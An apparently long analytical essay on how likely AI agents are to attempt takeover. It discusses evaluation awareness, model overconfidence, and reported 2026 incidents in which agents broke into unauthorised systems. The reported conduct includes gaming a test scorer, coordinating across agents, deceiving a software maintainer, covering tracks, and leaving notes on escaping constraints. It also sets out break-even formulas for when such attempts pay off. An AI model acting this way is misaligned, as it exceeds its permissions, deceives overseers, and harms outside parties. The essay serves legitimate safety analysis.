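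METR's main evidence that progress has sped up comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is less certain of its broader judgment that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, and wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

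The pace of progress can double without AI causing the whole increase. Suppose progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.4 units a year, so AI is making research about 1.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's finding can therefore be consistent with what Anthropic believed in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

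Employees give much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and METR found them hard to interpret. Even if they are roughly right for some tasks, overall progress could be far less than 12 times as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go only about twice as fast.

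METR may also have overstated the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports two of METR's caveats. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. The first caveat matters a lot here because choosing a research direction or noticing that a result looks wrong is hard to grade automatically.

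Agents still can't replace the researchers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. OpenAI estimates that its agents still fail at most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People who make the major decisions have a chance to notice when the work goes wrong, even if they read very little of it.

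How long this will last is much less clear. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the earlier ones, which seems doubtful for the work people have kept for themselves. But forecasters have recently been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

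Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought they were the right decision. In a small number of cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive. Much of the redacted evidence that METR did see had more than one plausible interpretation.

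Faster research would affect several steps of the estimate at once. People would have less time to check each change, and successors would be more capable. Suppose in a year's time the chance of going unnoticed rises from 20% to 40% and the chance of turning resources into decisive power rises from 0.5% to 5%. The illustrative odds would rise from one in 56,000 to about one in 2,800. The ambitious AI in the sabotage example would still decline if it had a 10% chance of being caught. It would go ahead if it thought the chance was below about 3.5% because people would mistake nearly all of its sabotage for honest errors.

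## Does the AI see the same odds as an outside observer?

An AI considering a rogue option decides based on its perceived odds, which are its own estimate of its chances. These can be higher or lower than the true odds, p. For example, a burglar who thinks a house is empty will break in even if the owner is asleep upstairs, while one who suspects a police trap will stay away even if the house is empty.

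### Opportunities that might be tests

AI companies often test models by giving them a fake chance to do something harmful. An AI that knows this has a reason to distrust any opportunity it sees. Suppose it gives probability t to the opportunity being a test. A fake opportunity can't lead to a real takeover, so its perceived odds are

(1 − t)p.

If p is 1% and the AI is 90% sure that it is in a test, its perceived odds are only 0.1%.

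An ambitious AI may attempt a takeover even if it strongly suspects a test, as long as the opportunity looks good enough. An attempt is worthwhile to the AI only if (1 − t)p is above its break-even odds, p*, so t has to be below 1 − p*/p. An AI with break-even odds of 1% would take a 2% opportunity only if it thought a test was less than 50% likely. It would take a 50% opportunity even if it was 97% sure it was in a test.

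Suspecting a test does more to discourage quiet sabotage, because testers read transcripts closely. In the earlier laboratory example, the agent had a 10% chance of getting caught and break-even odds of about 0.1%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a test, and that testers would certainly catch it, its overall chance of getting caught rises to 55%. That raises its break-even odds to nearly 0.6%, while the possibility of a test also halves its perceived odds of success.

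The best real opportunities may be the ones that look most like tests, because they are rare and testers can make as many fake ones as they like. Suppose a certain kind of opportunity is fake 99 times out of 100. An AI that sees one and can't tell whether it is real should be 99% sure that it is in a test. According to *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, Claude Mythos Preview can distinguish real tasks from tests with 78% accuracy. If it were equally accurate on real tasks and tests, an opportunity that looked real to it would still have about a 97% chance of being fake.

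An AI that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse, perhaps because it thinks nobody will be hurt. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that Mythos Preview took more dangerous actions when researchers manipulated it into believing it was in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case that may be similar, in which AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

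An AI that wants real power gains nothing by taking over a simulation, so suspecting that it is in one should still discourage a takeover attempt. That suspicion is less reassuring in an agent that only wants to finish its task, since models have also mistaken real networks for simulations. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that a consistent tendency to do serious harm because of such mistakes is an alignment failure, even if the model means no harm to anyone real. That seems right, because the developer is responsible for how a model forms its beliefs as well as for what it wants.

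### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, appears to be rare in ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had Astra write the next turn of each, while another model simulated the results of its commands. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original work, which a mixture of models had done, the figure was 0.76%. That suggests a low t for most coding tasks, though few of those tasks would have looked like a chance to gain power.

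The rate is much higher in tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found stated suspicion of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the lower of those settings. In one of these tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra may be more honest, or it may be better at spotting tests. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, with so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" either way.

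OpenAI has some evidence that suspicion of being tested doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the Codex simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was still about 57%. But the models could still have suspected a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI also measures "metagaming", a broader category in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. An older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, checks the written reasoning for this. It separately flags cases where the tested model seems to have acted on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI acknowledges that these flags don't prove the reasoning caused the behavior.

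The difficulty is clearest in a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted another system nearby that they could attack to get an answer. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra often reasoned about whether the main problem had been made impossible on purpose, and an agent that suspects this might also wonder why there was a convenient shortcut.

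Anthropic has the same difficulty, since it admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company also acknowledges that models may understand more about how people monitor them than researchers think. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts. It also has some arguments for safety that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring its models at work.

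Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. He is right about misaligned models, which are the ones that matter here. A model with no interest in power behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, but a model waiting for a real opportunity to take power has strong reason to behave well until it is confident it has found one.

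*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) introduces a way to measure both how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. It compares transcripts from tests that companies currently use with transcripts from real deployments. The second measure is especially useful for rating opportunities, because a model's average suspicion may differ greatly from its suspicion of a particular opportunity.

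### How well models judge their own abilities

An AI may also be wrong about what it can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell the easier tasks from the harder ones better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

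In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine jobs in a row. The model earned $1 for each accepted job it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Even after repeated failures, every model kept predicting that it would succeed more than half the time, but some became much more careful about which jobs they accepted. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs it was offered, while GPT-4.1 was still accepting nearly as many as before.

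The models' choices were roughly rational given the odds they stated. This is some evidence that models can weigh bets as the break-even formula assumes, at least when someone sets out the bet and asks for an estimate. But the stakes were tiny, and the researchers had turned off the models' hidden reasoning to prevent them from solving a task before estimating their chances.

A third experiment used 499 longer tasks, each allowing a model up to 70 actions. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models with extra reasoning did no better than those without it.

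More recent models have had similar trouble. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks, then had other copies of each model estimate the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

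Before the work began, Gemini's estimates of the chance of success averaged 99%. Some estimates were too low instead. When a copy of Opus 4.5 reviewed work in progress, its average estimate fell from 58% when the work was a quarter finished to 17% at three quarters, below the true figure of 27%. It lost slightly more confidence in the attempts that succeeded than in those that failed, so an AI with this habit might abandon a plan that was working.

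Overconfidence could greatly distort an AI's view of a takeover, because the errors at each step multiply. An agent with a true 10% chance of success at each of five steps has a one in 100,000 chance overall. If it overestimated each step by a factor of 2.1, as GPT-5.2-Codex did with finished code, it would put its overall odds at about one in 2,500. If it overestimated each by a factor of 4.5, as Gemini did before the work began, it would put them at about 1.8%, which is enough to tempt an AI with break-even odds of 1%.

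None of these studies measured models' confidence that they could take over the world. Models may be less confident about that than about fixing code, because an agent that has written thousands of programs has no similar experience of hiding from a government. Barkan and colleagues suggest testing how well models predict their success at evading monitors, which is much closer to the relevant skill. They also point out that overconfidence makes sandbagging harder. An overconfident model that tries to score slightly below its true ability will deliberately get too many questions wrong, and people may notice.

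Developers may also train this overconfidence away. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding small agents for stating a confidence that matched the eventual result. They became better at recognising early which tasks they would fail, with no drop in their success rate, but didn't clearly improve at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. The agents mostly worked in simple text-based worlds, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a frontier model. If it did work, it would make coding agents more useful, but also make a rogue agent better at choosing when to attempt a takeover.

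### Options the AI never considers

Many agents probably show restraint without estimating any odds. An agent repairing a payment form may never consider whether it could gain power, and considering that option is one of Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking.

How often an idea occurs to an agent can vary greatly between models. In a sample from the planted-system test, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated in 43% of runs about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. Astra did so in under 4% and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. Contacting another agent might lead to a rogue option, though it isn't itself a takeover attempt.

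OpenAI's monitor also had a category for misconduct that was part of a broader misaligned plan. It flagged no such case for either model in the 54,218 simulated Codex tasks. If the tasks were independent, the true rate of such flags is probably below about one in 18,000. The agents may hardly ever have thought of such plans, but they may also have thought of them and decided against them, or acted on them too subtly for the monitor to notice.

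Suppose an agent considers a takeover in only one of every 1,000 sessions. Then 100,000 sessions without a takeover attempt include only about 100 in which the agent considered one and decided against it. The other 99,900 show that the idea is rare, which is somewhat reassuring, but they don't show what the agent would do if it had the idea more often.

Other agents could supply the idea. OpenAI tested this with a simulated message board that encouraged actions such as disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. A model like Sol might therefore have a good record mainly because nobody has yet suggested anything bad to it.

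### What restraint shows when the AI is wrong

Whether we can learn anything from an AI's restraint depends on the odds of success it perceived. Each example below assumes an ambitious AI that has considered attempting a takeover and would break even on an attempt at 1% odds.

| Situation | True odds | Odds it expects if the opportunity is real | Chance it gives to a test | Perceived odds | Would it try? |
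|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident coding agent | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0% | 2% | Yes |
| Suspicious agent with a real opportunity | 50% | 50% | 99% | 0.5% | No |
| Overconfident and suspicious agent | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | No |
| Agent in a convincing test | 0 | 20% | 10% | 18% | Yes |

The overconfident coding agent's restraint is better evidence that it doesn't want power than its true odds suggest. If it had wanted power, it would have made an attempt that almost certainly failed, and people would probably have noticed. Across thousands of deployments, a model that was ambitious enough and greatly overrated itself should have failed visibly many times. The lack of any known attempt is therefore evidence against a model with both traits, but not against a more patient or realistic one.

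The suspicious agent has a far better opportunity, but its restraint is almost no evidence about whether it wants power, because it would hold back either way. It is also more dangerous than it appears from its record, since it could behave differently as soon as it became convinced that an opportunity was real.

Realism is valuable in a test because if an AI believes a fake takeover opportunity is real, researchers can learn as much about its motives as they would from a real one, without risking an actual takeover.

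### Finding out what the AI believes

The simplest way to learn what odds an AI sees is to read its reasoning, but a model may leave out the important part. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness that was "not always verbalized", and that its reasoning was harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning than its predecessors could, and has more control over what it does write. When OpenAI told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from transcripts in which the model hadn't mentioned a test, but cautioned that this alone was far from enough.

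Written reasoning can also exaggerate a change. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being in a test than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and their wording than to a large change in the model's reasoning. The share of transcripts that mention a test also doesn't give the value of t, because a model might raise the possibility in half of its transcripts and consider it only 5% likely each time.

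Researchers could instead ask the AI directly for its odds. Barkan and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence strongly predicted which jobs it accepted, so such answers aren't meaningless. But they depend on how the question is worded. In one coding task that Kaddour and colleagues used, one copy of a model reviewed a faulty change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct, while another copy, told to look for bugs, gave it 25%. A question about takeover might also make the AI suspect a test or consider an option it would otherwise have ignored. And an AI waiting for a better opportunity would have a good reason to say its chances were hopeless.

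A model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it, are harder for it to control than its words. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looks in these patterns for unspoken awareness of being evaluated and studies the effects of suppressing them. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that in 29% of evaluations, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, compared with 16% for the previous generation.

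This method is promising, but a pattern linked to tests may show only that the model is representing the idea of a test, not how likely it thinks a test is. Suppressing the pattern could also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so a change in behavior might have another cause. Anthropic can look for signs that a model suspects a test, but perceived odds also depend on what the model thinks would happen if the opportunity were real. That belief is more complicated to find, and a model that has never considered a takeover may not have it.

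## What do the unauthorised break-ins of 2026 say about these ratings?

There is no known case of an AI attempting a takeover, but in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly broke into computers that nobody had given them permission to use. Some of these break-ins were rogue options, because the agents were seeking access that their developers didn't intend them to have. Present agents therefore show restraint about takeover at most, not about power in general.

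All the cases below happened during tests of hacking skill, with the developers' usual filters against hacking turned off.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators meant this to be possible for every target, but they estimate that it is impossible for 30% to 40% of them.

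OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that these agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

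The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer, the software that would grade them, worked so that they could fool it. Transformer had reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without breaking into their targets. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check how they had got the flag.

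The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

The agents attacked another company to avoid failing a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't running. They could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

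The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

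Agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found little reasoning about how to hide from people. That finding is less certain than the counts of agents and messages, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators relied instead on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

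### Claude on the open internet

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude broke into real systems. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and a flag to find. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three of the incidents. It missed another from January, which it discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and Claude found no further incident of similar severity.

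| Model | What it did | What it believed, judging by its written reasoning | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database | The internet was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into other organisations' systems after its own target shut down | The internet was a replica | It recognised a real company and stopped |
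| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted an account | The company was real but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's information | The machine was part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. The company showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and those copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as real.

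Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. When these signs appeared just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged more often that the target might be real, in 88% of replays rather than about 11%. It still went ahead about as often as it did without them. It gave up its original route only when it received an unambiguous message that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

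Anthropic attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents to Claude's belief that the targets were simulated, but it now thinks it relied too heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs.

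These are Anthropic's findings about its own models. The company has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently.

### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the third case. In July, the institute ran seven models on a hacking challenge a total of 122 times, with internet access deliberately left on. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

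In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI believes the agents were trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed to succeed properly. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

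### Why the break-ins made sense for finishing a task

An agent that cares only about finishing its task may have good reason to try a break-in that will probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent values passing at 1 and failing at 0, and that it has a 1% chance of passing honestly and a 5% chance if it attacks another company. By the same reasoning as the break-even formula, it does better by attacking unless its dislike of hacking outweighs 0.04 on that scale. An agent with an impossible task has as little to lose as an AI that expects to be replaced.

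The ratings below are rough judgments based on what happened.

| Case | What the agent could gain | Chance that it would work | Cost of failure to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | A pass on an impossible task | Low, since they found no general way to fool the scorer | Almost none for most of them |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | The flag | Low, since the wrong machines installed its software | Wasted time |
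| Internal research model | The flag | Almost none on unrelated systems | Wasted time |
| Opus 4.7 | The flag | None, since the real company didn't have it | Wasted time |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The flag | None, since its target was unreachable | Wasted time |
| AISI's most serious run | Completion of the challenge | Low, since a person had to approve the code | Little, since it could try another route |

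Two of the Anthropic cases support this explanation. The early Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and then tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Anthropic also replayed the internal research model's run from the point where the target shut down, adding an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time. Quitting had become at least as good as continuing, so the model no longer had a reason to look for other systems.

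The same opportunities were poor ones for a takeover. If an agent at Hugging Face had the 5% chance of passing its test given above, and a one in 100,000 chance of turning its access into a takeover, it was 5,000 times more likely to pass than to take over. An agent that wanted only to pass would also have had little use for a successful takeover.

An agent that did want power would have found it hard to keep what it had gained. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board, including the attack's most important organisers, stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. The agents had completed the first of the estimate's five steps and part of the second, but they hadn't survived the response.

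### What the incidents change in the ratings

The break-ins are good reason to raise the estimates for the first two steps, exceeding permissions and going unnoticed. The first Anthropic incident happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. AISI noticed its agents' behavior after about three days, but only because the agents had sent unusual traffic out of its systems.

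In the earlier example, an ordinary coding agent had a 50% chance of succeeding at the first step and a 20% chance at the second. If these rose to 90% and 60%, its odds of takeover would rise more than fivefold, from one in 2 million to about one in 370,000. Those odds would still be far too low to make an attempt worthwhile for an AI with break-even odds of 1%.

Even this increase is probably too large for ordinary coding agents, because the agents in these tests were told to hack and lacked the usual filters. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's mistaken claims that the internet was simulated misled them too.

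The incidents also weaken the earlier argument that copies of a model would struggle to act together because they have no ready-made way to agree on a plan. OpenAI's agents didn't have one either, yet more than 50 were using the main message board within a few hours of its first message. They divided up the work, appointed organisers and eventually signed some messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

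All those agents shared some of OpenAI's internal systems, which customers' agents normally don't share. In AISI's test, however, an agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Any agent with internet access could do something similar. Coordination still seems easiest inside a laboratory, where thousands of agents may use the same systems, so the odds for laboratories should probably increase the most.

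### Whether to blame the agents or the tests

In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker gives two experts' views of the AISI incident. One of them, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it. In her view, people built agents to find weaknesses in software and put them in flawed or permissive tests, and the agents did what they had been asked to do. She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

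Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, puts more weight on the fact that the agents repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorised. He argues that developers have enormous commercial reasons to prevent this, and that the failure of several to do so suggests the problem is hard to fix. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls that attack "a major warning shot" and fears it might be the last.

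The developers' views are somewhere in between. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, but also that Claude should behave well when other protections fail. It sees the behavior as a more serious form of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. Transformer quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who expects such issues to matter more as models improve and recommends careful measurement, monitoring and transparency.

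Mitchell's explanation accounts well for agents using hacking skills in a hacking test. It is also the best explanation of the Opus 4.7 incident, since the model mistook the real company for part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run with a banner stating that access wasn't permitted, the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct note that access was prohibited stopped the activity completely.

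But faulty tests don't explain why hundreds of OpenAI's agents went ahead after recognising that the attack was out of scope. Nor do they explain the AISI runs in which the agent could have succeeded within the rules. Ordinary deployments also have wrong settings and impossible tasks, though people rarely ask agents to hack anything in them.

Agents stayed within the limits of the test in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, so the break-ins don't show that agents breach limits whenever doing so serves a goal. Newer models also seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on a real network.

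Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' tools. That seems unlikely in the AISI case, because a government body disclosed that its own test had gone wrong.

### Whether the agents weighed the cost of getting caught

A third possibility is that the agents barely considered what would happen if they were caught. The expected-value model would then predict their behavior poorly.

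OpenAI's agents did weigh some risks. One cancelled a planned experiment on the scorer shortly before submitting its work, because it estimated that the experiment had under a 5% chance of helping and perhaps over a 20% chance of doing damage. Other agents took part in experiments that could end their own runs. The organisers often recruited agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One such agent, which still had a large budget, hesitated before deciding that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational. This reasoning is very close to that behind the break-even formula.

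The agents mostly weighed risks to a task, either their own or another agent's. They rarely reasoned about people catching them, which could mean that they didn't think of it or didn't care. Setting the formula's penalty for discovery to zero covers both cases and leaves only inhibition to prevent an attempt.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with any version of the formula. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model's options and their consequences were much the same in both cases, so an agent that weighed them consistently should have stopped about equally often. Mythos 5 seems to have continued partly because it had already started.

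In another replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. The formula assumes that an agent estimates its odds first and then decides, but Mythos 5 seems to have adjusted its estimate to suit a decision it had already made.

The expected-value model therefore seems better at explaining when agents are tempted to break rules than at predicting when they will stop, so it is risky to rely on low odds of takeover to deter an agent from trying.

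### What the agents didn't try

No published account describes an agent using a break-in to begin a takeover, which is some evidence against the idea that these models want power and will grab at it recklessly. If an agent had sought lasting power as carelessly as Mythos 5 sought a flag, it would probably have left obvious signs. Anthropic searched widely and found none, though it was searching for break-ins, not hidden ambitions.

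As before, it is much weaker evidence about a patient AI, because such an AI could have helped with the cheating, as the other agents did, or stayed out of it.

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that their Hugging Face investigation would not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or anything that happened after 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents broke into more of its own infrastructure after that date. By 13 July, the agents had also obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the investigators don't know whether the agents used them.

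The agents did seek power in a smaller sense, since two thirds of the sample wanted infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later. They apparently wanted these for cheating, but the same access could serve many other purposes. One agent found that it could shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided against it because of "huge ethical risks", but it kept using its stolen access to look around.

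A separate incident at OpenAI is closer to an attempt to gain lasting freedom. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. The notes could help later agents seek power, but they could equally help them finish tasks that the constraints had made difficult.

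## How much should an AI's restraint change our minds?

A cashier who leaves an open vault alone gives stronger evidence of honesty than one who leaves a coin alone. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how much an AI's restraint in a given case should change our minds.

### The calculation

A would-be defector is an AI that would attempt a takeover given a good enough chance, and a trustworthy AI is one that never would. Let q be the share of would-be defectors that would have acted on a particular opportunity because their perceived odds were above their break-even odds. The others hold back, as a trustworthy AI does.

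So a trustworthy AI shows restraint with probability 1, and a would-be defector shows it with probability 1 − q. Dividing the first by the second gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

Bayes factor for trustworthiness = 1 / (1 − q)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI models (20%) are would-be defectors, and that each model gets an opportunity good enough to tempt half of the would-be defectors. One hundred models make an attempt and reveal themselves. Of the 900 that hold back, 100 are still would-be defectors, so the chance that any one of them is a would-be defector has fallen from 20% to 11.1%.

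| q | Bayes factor | Chance of a would-be defector after restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 19.8% |
| 50% | 2 | 11.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.2% |

The 20% starting point is arbitrary, but the Bayes factor doesn't depend on it, so people with different starting points should still agree on how strong the new evidence is. After restraint with q at 90%, someone who started at 50% should end at about 9%, and someone who started at 2% at about 0.2%.

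On these assumptions, a single takeover attempt would prove that an AI was a would-be defector, but real misconduct is more ambiguous. Anthropic's small increase in its misalignment rating after the cybersecurity incidents seems reasonable, since the models were apparently only trying to finish a task.

### What determines q

Nobody has measured q for any deployment, because nobody knows what break-even odds a misaligned AI would have. We can still use invented numbers to show how q behaves. Suppose 1% of would-be defectors have break-even odds of one in a million, 9% have odds of 1%, 40% have odds of 10%, 40% have odds of 50%, and 10% have odds of 90%.

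| Opportunity | Perceived odds | q | Chance of a would-be defector after restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 1 in 2 million | 0 | 20% |
| Coding agent with cloud credentials | 1 in 250,000 | 1% | 19.8% |
| Research agent in a laboratory | 1 in 56,000 | 1% | 19.8% |
| Fairly good opportunity | 5% | 10% | 18.4% |
| Good opportunity | 20% | 50% | 11.1% |
| Very good opportunity | 60% | 90% | 2.4% |

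The first three rows use the illustrative odds from earlier and assume that the AI estimates them accurately. The laboratory agent's odds are 36 times those of the ordinary coding agent, yet its restraint is barely more informative. Better odds make restraint more informative only if they exceed the break-even odds of more would-be defectors, and few would-be defectors have break-even odds between those two agents' odds.

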